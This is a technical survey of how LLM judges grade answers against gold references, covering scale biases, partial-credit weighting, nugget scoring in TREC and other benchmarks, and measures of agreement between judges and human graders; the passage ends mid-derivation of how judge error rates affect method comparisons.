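Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on 13 numeric scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult open-ended prompts, the average was 97.4 on the 0-to-5 scale, 93.3 on the 0-to-10 scale, 89.9 on the 0.74-to-1.48 scale, and 88.3 on the 0.3-to-0.7 scale. Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0-to-5 scale.

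The main cause seems to be that the judge tends to give certain numbers and doesn't fully adjust to the limits of the scale. On the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, a score that converts to only 80 out of 100. On the 0-to-5 scale, it gave the maximum, which converts to 100, in 78.9% of cases.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 64.8% of scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 range had differed from the 0-to-5 result by more than 10 points, and the instruction cut that share to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The instruction apparently helps most when it is clear what a fully correct response looks like.

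In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, an overlapping group of researchers (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reversed a five-point scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then subtracted each reversed score from 6 to make it comparable with the normal one. If a judge followed the descriptions, the two scores would match.

Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so the researchers also ran the normal scale twice. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks, and in 34 of the 35 combinations, the normal and reversed scores agreed less often than the two normal runs did. Gemma-4-31B, for example, repeated its own score 97.7% of the time on a set of summaries but matched it only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. GPT-5.4 was less consistent between normal runs, at 86.2%, but lost only about four percentage points after the reversal. The researchers propose averaging the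 scores from both directions, which takes an extra judge call for every response.

Both studies used numeric scales, so applying their findings to word labels is an inference. Asking the judge for "yes", "partial" or "no" and having a program convert the word to a number should avoid the effects described here, because there is no maximum score for the judge to miss and no need to explain which end of the scale is good. But word labels could have their own biases. A judge might overuse "partial" as a safe middle choice, or favour whichever label the prompt lists first.

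A team can check for an order effect by using the reversal study's design on only a few hundred responses. It grades them twice with the labels in one order and once with the order reversed, then checks whether reversing the order changes more grades than repeating it did. The other study's remedy also applies to word labels. The prompt should define exactly when a response deserves "yes", as well as describe the faults that rule it out.

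### From three labels to one score

Suppose a method answers *N* questions and gets *Y* yes labels and *P* partial labels. If a partial answer is worth *w*, the method's score is:

S = (Y + wP) / N

The usual weight is *w* = 0.5, but this is only a convention. The labels rank yes above partial and partial above no, but they don't measure the distance between them. For example, Response B is enough for a reader who wants to know what went wrong with the migration, but worthless to one who needs the new date. Cai and colleagues in effect set *w* to 0, while a binary prompt that accepts most partial answers in effect sets it close to 1.

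The choice of weight can decide which method wins. Consider two methods on 100 questions:

| | Yes | Partial | No | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Method 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Method 1 has more complete answers, and method 2 has fewer failures. If a partial answer earns *w* points, their scores are equal when 30 + 10*w* = 20 + 40*w*, which gives *w* = 1/3 and a score of 33.3% for each. Method 2 leads when *w* is higher, by five points at the conventional 0.5, and method 1 leads when *w* is lower, for example at 0.25.

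There is an easy way to tell whether a ranking depends on the weight. The difference between two methods' scores is:

S₁ − S₂ = [(Y₁ − Y₂) + w(P₁ − P₂)] / N

As *w* rises from 0 to 1, this difference changes in a straight line. At *w* = 0 it compares only the yes counts, and at *w* = 1 it compares the yes and partial counts combined. If one method leads on both comparisons, it leads at every weight in between. If each method leads on one of them, the ranking flips at:

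w = (Y₁ − Y₂) / (P₂ − P₁)

When the flip point is near 0.5, the ranking depends almost entirely on the convention. For example, if method 2 had 30 partial answers instead of 40, the flip point would be exactly 0.5 and the two methods would tie at 35%.

*N* also needs a rule, because judges sometimes return output the program can't read. *OmniMemBench* leaves out missing responses and invalid judge outputs instead of counting them as zero. Suppose a method has 40 yes labels, 20 partial, 35 no and five unreadable verdicts. Its score at *w* = 0.5 is 50 out of 95, or 52.6%, if the five are left out, and 50.0% if they count as zero. Leaving them out can favour a method whose responses often lead to unreadable verdicts. For some comparisons, *OmniMemBench* partly avoids this problem by using only the questions with valid scores in every setting compared.

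Researchers who use three-level labels should publish the number of yes, partial and no labels for each method, along with the number of unreadable verdicts. If partial answers earn half credit, a score of 40% on 100 questions could come from 40 complete answers and 60 failures, or from 80 partial answers and 20 failures. With the counts, readers can tell these cases apart and recalculate the ranking using whatever weight for partial answers suits their own use.

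## Should the judge grade the whole answer or each fact in it?

A single label doesn't show how much of the gold answer a response contains. If the gold answer has four facts, a response with one of them and a response with three can both be labeled "partial" and score 0.5. Nugget scoring distinguishes the two by grading each nugget, a fact or requirement that can be checked on its own and is usually a short phrase.

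### How nugget scoring works

A person or a language model first splits the gold answer into nuggets. The migration answer has four: a backup restore test failed, the failure affected two of five servers, the team will fix the restore script, and it will retry in the second week of March. The judge then gives each nugget 1 if the response supports it and 0 if not. Some schemes also allow 0.5 for partial support. With *k* nuggets and a mark *s* for each, the score is the average:

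S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k

Response B, which gives only the failed restore test, scores 1/4, or 0.25. A single "partial" label would give it 0.5.

Some facts matter more than others, so a scorer can also give each nugget a weight *w*:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

The migration question asks for the cause and the new plan, so the number of servers is a side detail. In the table below, that nugget has a weight of 0.5 and the others have a weight of 1. The table adds two of the boundary cases discussed earlier to the usual three responses. D leaves out only the number of servers, and E's only mistake is April instead of March.

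| Response | Nuggets supported | Equal weights | Servers at half weight | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, complete paraphrase | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B, failed test only | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| C, on topic but wrong | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| D, no number of servers | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.5 or 1 |
| E, wrong month | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0 or 0.5 |

With equal weights, D and E tie, even though someone relying on E would go to the migration in the wrong month. Weighting puts D ahead, but E still scores 0.71 because nugget scoring penalizes a wrong date no more than a missing one.

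The choice can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method gives a quarter of the facts on every question, while another gives complete answers to 40% of the questions and nothing useful on the rest. With a single label per answer and half credit for partial answers, the first method scores 50% and the second 40%. Scored by nuggets, the individual facts in each answer, the first gets 25% and the second 40%.

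### The TREC 2024 procedure

Nugget scoring is older than LLM judges. In 2003, assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used it to grade answers for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), its yearly evaluation of search systems. They listed the facts relevant to a question, decided which ones a good answer must have, and marked whether each response contained them.

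Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, automated the procedure for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds. Participants answered 301 queries from Bing's search logs in up to 400 words each. There were no gold answers to split, so the nuggets came from web passages:

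1. NIST assessors or a language model pick out the passages that are at least related to the query.
2. GPT-4o reads these passages ten at a time and keeps revising a list of at most 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long, with the most important first.
3. GPT-4o marks each nugget "vital" (a good answer must have it) or "okay" (worthwhile but not essential). The program keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-4o receives the query, a response and up to ten nuggets, and labels each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

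In a more manual version, NIST assessors edited the 30 draft nuggets, decided which were vital and labelled the responses themselves.

One of the published examples is a response to the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". The automatic procedure produced nine vital and six okay nuggets. GPT-4o judged four of the vital nuggets supported and three partly supported. It judged two of the okay nuggets supported and the other four partly supported. The track's formulas turn these labels into six different scores:

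| Nuggets counted | Partial support worth 0.5 | Partial support worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All 15, equal weights | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| All 15, okay nuggets at half weight | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| The nine vital nuggets only | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The track's main score is the strictest version of the last row, the share of vital nuggets with full support. This response scores 0.44. The judge still assigns three labels, but partial support adds nothing to this score. In the manual version, the edited list had six vital nuggets and the assessor found only one of them in the same response, so it scored 0.17.

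In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) kept the strict score for the following year's track. But they give half marks for a citation when the cited document supports only part of the sentence.

The 2025 queries are several sentences long and ask about several things, so the track also groups the nuggets by the part of the query they answer. A response covers a part if it fully supports at least one nugget in that group. The migration question has two parts, the cause and the new plan. Response B covers one, so a coverage score would put it back at 0.5.

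### Half marks for a single fact

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi et al., 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark of long-term memory with 100 synthetic conversations of up to 10 million tokens and 20 questions on each. Annotators split each ideal answer into nuggets that make sense on their own. An LLM judge gives each nugget 0, 0.5 for partial support, or 1, and the question's score is the average.

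A half mark is rarely useful if a nugget contains only one fact. The 2003 TREC definition required a fact that an assessor could mark present or absent. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST assessors labelled only 3.5–6.6% of nuggets partly supported in 2024, although GPT-4o used the label far more often. Half marks are most useful for nuggets that still combine two details, such as "Retry in the second week of March", since a response could include the month without the week. But a lenient judge could also give Response C half a mark on this nugget for its statement that the migration will go ahead later, which would raise C's score from 0 to 0.125.

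BEAM has a separate rule for questions about the order of events, because a plain nugget average would give full marks to the right events in the wrong order. A language model first matches the events in the response to those in the gold answer, with a yes or no for each pair. The program then computes Kendall's tau-b, a measure of agreement between two orderings. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If a response lists four events and swaps the last two, five pairs are right and one is wrong, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. A complete reversal scores −1. Tavakoli and colleagues intend the measure to capture missing events as well as order, but tau-b is calculated only from the items in the sequence, so an omitted event lowers the score only if the program gives it a place there, such as tied for last.

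Allowing half marks doesn't always raise scores much above zero. One set of BEAM questions tests whether a model notices that the user has contradicted themselves. Across all models, methods and conversation lengths in the main results, scores on these questions ranged from 0 to 0.053.

### Asking only yes or no about each fact

A judge can also answer yes or no for each nugget, with partial credit coming from the average of those answers. *OmniMemBench* does this for its summary questions, which have 6 to 10 nuggets each. The score is the share of nuggets that the response covers. A question with ten nuggets therefore has 11 possible scores, and the judge never has to decide what "partial" means.

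*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) takes yes-or-no grading further, with 15 criteria for each of its 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an acquisition offer. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, receives the response and one criterion at a time, so a strong point cannot make up for a missing one. Maloo bases this design on an OpenAI finding that language models classify specific claims more accurately than they rate whole responses. The judge passes a criterion if the response addresses its substance, even imperfectly.

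KWBench doesn't simply average the 15 results. Five criteria are mandatory, and a response that fails any of them scores 0. A response that passes all five gets:

score = 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*

Here *g* is the share of five "good-to-have" criteria that the response meets, and *i* is the share of five "ideal" ones. A response that meets three good-to-have criteria and two ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.71.

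The mandatory criteria exist because an average can reward polished work on the wrong problem. Responses that scored 0 still met about half of the other ten criteria, which alone would earn them about 0.30 without the mandatory rule. One task asks for a performance plan for an engineer who has sued a previous employer. Maloo argues that one badly chosen goal could undermine the whole document in court, however good the rest is.

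However, a rule like this can recreate the floor effect. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed all the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks, and the top 12 models averaged between 8.1% and 22.6% overall. If the migration question made the cause, the fix and the date mandatory, B would score 0, as it did under exact match. Mandatory facts make sense when an answer without them is useless or harmful, but they are a poor choice for comparing methods that rarely get everything right.

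### Penalising unsupported additions

Most of these scores measure only recall, so they don't penalise a response for adding false or irrelevant material. Longer answers also have room for more nuggets, and they generally scored higher in the 2024 TREC results.

ChJGBench, a benchmark in which models write parts of Chinese court judgments, counts additions too. For three of its 13 measures, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, split both the real judgment and the model's version into lists of points. A language model compares every point in one list with every point in the other and labels each pair equivalent (1), partially equivalent (0.5) or not equivalent (0). A program then pairs up the points so that the total, *W*, is as high as possible, using each point at most once. With *m* points in the gold list and *n* in the response, the score is:

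F1 = 2*W* / (*m* + *n*)

This has the same form as token F1, with points in place of words. The earlier response that gives the whole migration answer but adds an invented contractor has a recall of 4 out of 4 and an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 5), or 0.89. Response B contains one point, which is correct, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 1), or 0.40. This is higher than its nugget score of 0.25 because B adds nothing unsupported.

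The formula penalises any detail in the response that isn't in the gold answer, even if it is true and useful. It is therefore safest when the gold answer is meant to be complete, such as a court's list of rulings. It is less suitable for a question about meeting notes, where the gold answer may be one sentence from a much longer discussion.

The score also depends on how the model splits the response. Suppose it extracts only three points from Response A and keeps "restoring from backup did not work on 2 of the 5 machines" as one of them. That point covers two gold nuggets but can match only one, and the judge may call the match partial because the point is broader than the nugget. If it does, *W* is 2.5 and the score is 5/7, or 0.71, even though the response is completely correct. Hu and colleagues found that some of their judge's disagreements with human annotators came from similar differences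 in level of detail.

### What nugget scoring costs

Judging each nugget separately takes 800 calls per method for 200 questions with four nuggets each, compared with 200 calls for whole-answer labels. Grading one run of one model on KWBench takes 3,345 calls. The TREC procedure reduces the number of calls by sending up to ten nuggets at a time, but the judge then sees the other nuggets while grading each one, which Maloo's design avoids.

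Preparing the nuggets also takes time. Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report that TREC assessors spent about an hour per query editing GPT-4o's drafts and about 2.5 hours per query writing nuggets from scratch. The assessors had to read many passages for each query, so splitting a one-sentence gold answer into nuggets should be much quicker.

A larger problem is that there is no single correct way to split an answer. Someone might divide the last migration nugget into "the team will retry" and "in the second week of March". Response C says that the team will migrate later, so it would now support one of five nuggets and score 0.20. Response B also supports one of five, so C, which is wrong, would tie with B, which is accurate but incomplete. If the failed test and the number of servers are instead merged into one nugget, a strict yes-or-no judge gives B no credit. *OmniMemBench* uses a fixed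 list for all methods, which keeps the comparison consistent but doesn't correct a bad split.

Weighting facts by importance can help, but people and models don't always rate importance the same way. In the triangle-trade example, GPT-4o labeled the fact that African rulers benefited from the slave trade "vital" and the fact that they transported captives to coastal forts "okay". The NIST assessor, who saw the draft nuggets without importance labels, gave both facts the opposite label.

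Nugget scoring can also reward fragments that don't answer the question. "Something happened on two of five servers" would earn 0.25 on the migration question, as much as B, although it gives neither the cause nor the new plan. A judge checking only for the failed restore test might also accept a hedged answer that blames either that test or a security scan. One remedy is to add criteria for predictable mistakes, such as "does not give a security failure as a possible cause". In KWBench, 28% of the mandatory criteria require a response to avoid a specific error.

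### When one label is enough

A gold answer with only one fact can't be split. With two equally important facts, yes-or-no nuggets can give only 0, 0.5 or 1, so a three-level label gives the same scores if the prompt defines "partial" as exactly one of the two. *OmniMemBench* divides its questions roughly this way. Seven of its eight question types have concise gold answers and get a single label, and only the summary questions get nuggets.

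A single label also suits facts that are useful only together, such as a drug and its dose. Half credit for the right drug at a dangerous dose would be misleading, so the prompt can include a rule to label that response "no".

Grading by nugget is worth the extra work when a gold answer has three or more facts that are useful separately. This applies to the migration answer if the benchmark is meant to measure how much detail a method retains. If the benchmark only needs to show whether a method's answer explains the delay and gives the new plan, a three-level label is enough, with "partial" meaning that the answer contains one of those two parts.

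## How far do judges agree with people, and which answers do they misgrade?

A judge's labels are useful only if careful human graders would mostly give the same ones, whether the judge grades whole answers or single facts. Researchers check this by having people grade a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the judge's. The result depends a lot on how they measure agreement, and a single agreement figure can hide errors that favour one method over another.

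### Cohen's kappa

Suppose a person and a judge each label the same 100 responses (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge: yes | Judge: partial | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 36 | 3 | 1 | 40 |
| Person: partial | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Person: no | 1 | 5 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 43 | 18 | 39 | 100 |

The person and the judge agree on 36 + 10 + 34 = 80 responses, so their raw agreement is 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The person labels 40% of responses yes and the judge labels 43% yes, so if both picked labels at random at their own rates, they would agree on yes for 0.40 × 0.43 = 17.2% of responses. They would also agree on partial for 3.6% and on no for 15.6%, which brings chance agreement to 36.4%.

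Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the remaining agreement, beyond chance, that the two raters achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.364) / (1 − 0.364) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many papers call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect", following a scale from 1977. These labels are a convention, and a judge with "almost perfect" agreement can still rank two methods in the wrong order.

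Ordinary kappa treats a yes against a partial as just as bad as a yes against a no. Weighted kappa gives a larger penalty to labels that are further apart. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it is 0.25 for neighbouring labels and 1 for yes against no:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

The table has 18 disagreements between neighbouring labels and two between yes and no, for an average penalty of (18 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / 100 = 0.065. By chance, 30.8% of label pairs would be neighbouring disagreements and 32.8% would be disagreements between yes and no, for an average penalty of 0.405. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.065 / 0.405 = 0.84.

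The same 100 pairs of labels give 80% raw agreement, a kappa of 0.69 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84, so a paper needs to state which measure it uses. In a real example from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge gave the same score as a panel of five experts on only 66.7% of items on a five-level scale, but the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84 because 98.5% of the scores were within one level.

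Quadratic weights make sense when an error of one grade has little effect on the final score. They are a poor way to check whether a judge uses "partial" correctly, because they apply only a small penalty when the judge confuses it with an adjacent grade.

### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

Raw agreement is most misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If only 10 of 100 responses on a hard benchmark are correct, a judge that marks every response as wrong agrees with people 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A judge that accepts six of the ten correct responses and four of the wrong ones reaches 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.56. If half the responses were correct and the judge also accepted half, 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

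*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges with human labels. One test used MT-Bench, in which human experts made 2,391 comparisons between pairs of chatbot responses, picking the better one or calling a tie. The judges' raw agreement with the experts was 79–85%, but their kappas were only 0.38–0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but that can't be the whole explanation. With chance agreement of one third, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the reported value of about 0.48. Chance agreement would have to be about 71% to give a kappa that low.

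The two figures more likely differ because they cover different items. The raw percentage leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A tie is MT-Bench's middle label, much like "partial", and judges may be bad at recognising it. If so, the raw figure overstates agreement partly because it leaves out the hardest label. Three-level scores can have the same problem if a paper reports agreement only on the clear yes and no cases.

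MT-Bench measures preferences and has no gold answers for most of its questions, so a judge's kappa on it doesn't measure how well the judge would compare a response with a reference. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, the same 21 judges had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88, and their ranking changed, with Llama 3.3 70B dropping from fifth place on MT-Bench to 20th.

A judge can also be very consistent and still be wrong, so getting the same scores from two runs doesn't replace checking the judge against people. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its own verdicts on MT-Bench (a reliability of 0.992), but its kappa with the JudgeBench labels was only 0.29.

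### How well people agree with each other

Human graders also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement to expect from a judge. Han and colleagues' comparison of 54 judges is especially relevant because people scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1 against a gold answer. Three people graded each of the 1,994 responses, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.801.

The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, had an average kappa of 0.813 with the same people. Of the 54 judges, 27 reached the top tier, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score and a kappa no more than one standard deviation below the human average. Han and colleagues added the kappa test because a constant bias doesn't affect correlation. In their example, a judge that scores every response about 0.3 too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

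These results are encouraging for three-level grading, though the conditions were favourable. The graders had domain expertise and had passed a 350-task pilot that required 80% accuracy. Less practised graders would probably agree less often with each other and with a judge. Mixtral 8x22B, the top judge, was also one of the four models that wrote the responses, so it graded some of its own answers. Kappa measures agreement across all three labels together, so a high kappa doesn't guarantee that a judge applies the middle label well.

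Human raters agree with each other much more on some items than on others. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items of three benchmarks by how far the raters agreed. Depending on the benchmark, 29–60% of items had only partial consensus and 3–50% had low consensus. Researchers usually merge the ratings into one human label per item before comparing them with the judge's, which hides these differences.

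Merging several people's ratings into one label can also make a judge look better than people. The merged label is steadier than any one person's rating, so a judge may match it more often than two people match each other without being a better grader than either. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* uses two fairer comparisons. The first compares the judge's agreement with each individual rater to the raters' agreement with each other. The second leaves out one rater, merges the other ratings, and checks whether the judge or the left-out rater is closer to the merged label.

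Agreement can also vary between tasks on the same benchmark. *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark of newly coined Korean words, had an expert check the judge's grading without seeing its labels. The expert and the judge agreed on 91% of answers in the word-only condition (κ = 0.85), but on only 72% of definitions in the condition that included the word's usage (κ = 0.57).

### Which answers do binary judges get wrong?

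Two papers on memory benchmarks checked a binary judge against people and found similar agreement but opposite errors. For *MemLens*, three people labelled 484 responses and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LAZYMEM*, had three experts check every verdict behind their main results and took the majority decision. (They are not the team behind SciEGQA.)

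| Benchmark | Judge | Verdicts checked | Agreement | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MemLens* | Qwen3-VL-235B | 484 | 93.6% | 29 | 2 |
| LoCoMo, in Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,768 | 92.2% | 1 | 293 |
| LongMemEval, in Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,300 | 97.4% | 16 | 18 |

The MemLens judge had a kappa of 0.86, and the published LoCoMo scores and error counts imply a kappa of about 0.84 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Despite the similar kappas, the MemLens judge made scores too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made LoCoMo scores too low. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, so a paper should also report how many wrong answers the judge accepted and how many correct ones it rejected.

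The MemLens judge accepted 29 wrong answers, 11 of which were partial matches on questions about a specific fact. In another 10 cases, the judge counted a hedged reply to an unanswerable question as a proper refusal. Nine of those 10 came from earlier runs that no longer affect the published results.

In an audit on LoCoMo, Yu and colleagues found that the judge often rejected correct answers over small differences in wording, such as "3" against "3 weddings" or "45 minutes" against "45 minutes each way". The judge also failed to match relative dates, such as "last week", with the date in the gold answer. Sometimes it ignored a correct answer because the response added a caution such as "no exact date is given".

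Hedging can therefore raise or lower a method's score, depending on the judge and the question. The papers used different judge models, instructions and questions, so their results don't show which of these caused the opposite biases.

Neither agreement figure reliably shows how often the judge errs. MemLens deliberately included hard cases in its sample, which probably lowered agreement. In the LazyMem audit, the experts saw the judge's verdict before deciding, which may have swayed some of them towards it and raised agreement.

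#### Full marks for partial answers

*MemLens* also has a larger check without human graders. A program rescored 12,234 answers that could be checked by rule, such as counts, prices, dates and the order of events. The judge gave these answers an average score of 42.3%, and the program gave them 37.8%. Some of this difference may come from correct answers in a format the rules didn't recognise.

The largest gap was on questions that ask for events in order, where the judge's score was 27.5% and the rule-based score was 15.0%. The judge gave full marks to nearly correct sequences.

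This leniency also changed some rankings. Only seven of the judge's top ten systems were in the top ten under the rules. The other three wrote long justifications that the judge accepted but that failed under the rules.

Judges may not favor a response for its length alone. In the MT-Bench comparisons, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between two responses (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), though they caution that this may not hold with other instructions. A long response can still benefit if it mentions several possibilities and the judge finds the gold answer among them.

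#### Faulty gold answers

A judge can follow its instructions and still reject a correct response if the gold answer is wrong. Yu and colleagues found errors in the gold answers to 19 of the 314 LoCoMo questions they used, or about 6%. Some had the wrong person or date, and others included details about timing that the conversation didn't support.

If the judge followed these gold answers strictly, a method that answered every question correctly would score only 295 out of 314, or 93.9%. A method that made the same mistakes as the benchmark's makers would score higher. The loss of about six percentage points is larger than many of the differences between methods on this benchmark. For example, five of the systems Yu and colleagues tested had raw scores between 66% and 69%.

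A judge that is given only the question, the gold answer and the response is unlikely to detect an error in the gold answer. Someone with access to the original conversation has to check the gold answers, ideally before any method runs.

#### Agreement on one method's answers

*AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents on long tasks, reports that its judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. At least two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. All 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, so the result is good evidence about the judge's accuracy on that model's answers, but it doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate on answers from other models or memory systems, which may word them differently.

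### Is "partial" the least reliable label?

In the nugget experiments at TREC 2024, Pradeep and colleagues had NIST assessors and GPT-4o use three labels to judge whether responses supported the same nuggets, so the two can be compared directly. The assessors had produced one set of nuggets by editing model drafts and had written the other from scratch.

| Nuggets | Labelled by | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
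|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited drafts | Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| Edited drafts | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Written from scratch | Assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| Written from scratch | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o used "partly supported" about three times as often as the assessors on the edited nuggets and five times as often on the others. On the edited nuggets, both assigned "supported" in 23.8% of cases and "not supported" in 47.6%. The assessors used "partly supported" in only 6.6% of cases, so overall agreement was between 71.4% and 78.0%. That puts kappa between 0.50 and 0.62, well below the values for the binary judges above.

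Half credit nevertheless brings GPT-4o's average scores closer to the assessors'. If only full support counts, GPT-4o's average is 8.4 points below the assessors' on the edited nuggets and 9.0 points below on the others. If partial support earns half credit, the differences shrink to about two points. GPT-4o seems to have labeled many nuggets "partly supported" that an assessor would have called supported, and half credit makes up for some of that.

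Pradeep and colleagues warn that these differences may be specific to their model and prompt. Only one assessor labelled each set of nuggets, so the data can't show how often two assessors would have disagreed about partial support.

Pradeep and colleagues compared a fully automatic procedure with one in which assessors edited the nuggets and assigned the labels. The two procedures agreed much better on the ranking of systems across all queries than on single queries. On the strict score for vital nuggets, Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.887 for the systems' overall scores but averaged only 0.490 on individual queries. When both procedures used the same edited nuggets, so that only the labelling differed, the per-query average rose to 0.662. Errors on single answers can largely cancel out over many queries, provided they don't favour particular systems.

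#### Different meanings of "partial"

Some disagreements are about what "partial" means. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a paper about memory for language models, had six other models regrade 100 answers that its judge had already graded, using the same rubric. The panel's majority upheld 74 of the 76 verdicts of correct, wrong or abstain, but changed 19 of the 24 "partial" verdicts, 13 to correct and six to abstain.

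The original judge had used "partial" for incomplete answers, while the rubric reserved it for "contaminated" ones, which presumably means correct answers with something false mixed in. Both definitions are common in published prompts, as the earlier boundary cases showed. The panel was made up of models, so its majority could be wrong too. Still, the sharp difference between "partial" and the other labels suggests that the judge misunderstood one definition, which a clearer prompt might fix, rather than that it is unreliable in general.

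#### Does partial credit only add ambiguity?

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against the middle label. The benchmark tests "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports, on 101 tasks. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for these reports, and an LLM judge marks each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Nine experts also graded 303 reports for comparison with the judge.

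The paper measures agreement with macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the person agrees when the judge uses the label) with recall (how often the judge uses the label when the person does). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Across three judge models and three agents, macro-F1 ranged from 0.527 to 0.567 with three labels and from 0.717 to 0.760 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

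Part of that difference arises because the two-label version counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which turns every disagreement between those two labels into an agreement. Merging the same two labels in the invented table at the start of this section raises raw agreement from 80% to 89% and macro-F1 from 0.75 to 0.89, although neither the person nor the judge changed any verdicts.

The two averages also have different chance levels. A judge that guesses at random, using each label as often as people do, has an expected macro-F1 of about 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. Rescaling the scores as kappa does, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, changes the two-label average from 0.73 to 0.46 and the three-label average from 0.55 to 0.32. The gap narrows from about 18.5 points to 14, so the middle label did reduce agreement with people, but part of the published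 gap comes from the difference in chance levels.

The claim about discriminative power needs different evidence, because macro-F1 measures agreement with people and not how well scores separate agents. The agents' own scores are more relevant:

| Agent | Three labels | Two labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 | 0.067 |
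| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 | 0.079 |

Both versions rank the agents in the same order. The gap between first and last is 0.111 with three labels and 0.128 with two, so partial credit made the scores slightly more alike. The gap narrowed because Perplexity's agent, which had the lowest score, gained the most from half credit (last column).

This supports the conclusion for these three agents but is too little evidence for a general rule. The agents' order was the same either way, and a slightly smaller gap could still be easier to detect if the scores were also less noisy. The criteria also differ from long gold answers because each covers a single requirement. As with nuggets, a middle label adds less to them than to a whole answer with several facts.

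Sharma and colleagues also found that adding short examples to the criteria removed some of the ambiguity, raising three-label macro-F1 by 2.5 to 3.6 points. The judges agreed better with people on mandatory criteria than on optional ones.

### How judge errors change a comparison

A judge doesn't need to be perfect to rank methods correctly, but its errors need to affect all of them in much the same way. For a binary judge, two rates describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong responses that it rejects. If a method's true accuracy is *p*, its expected score is:

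score = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first part comes from correct responses that the judge accepts, and the second from wrong responses that it accepts by mistake. If two methods have true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the judge has the same error rates for both, subtracting one score from the other gives:

score₁ − score₂ = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

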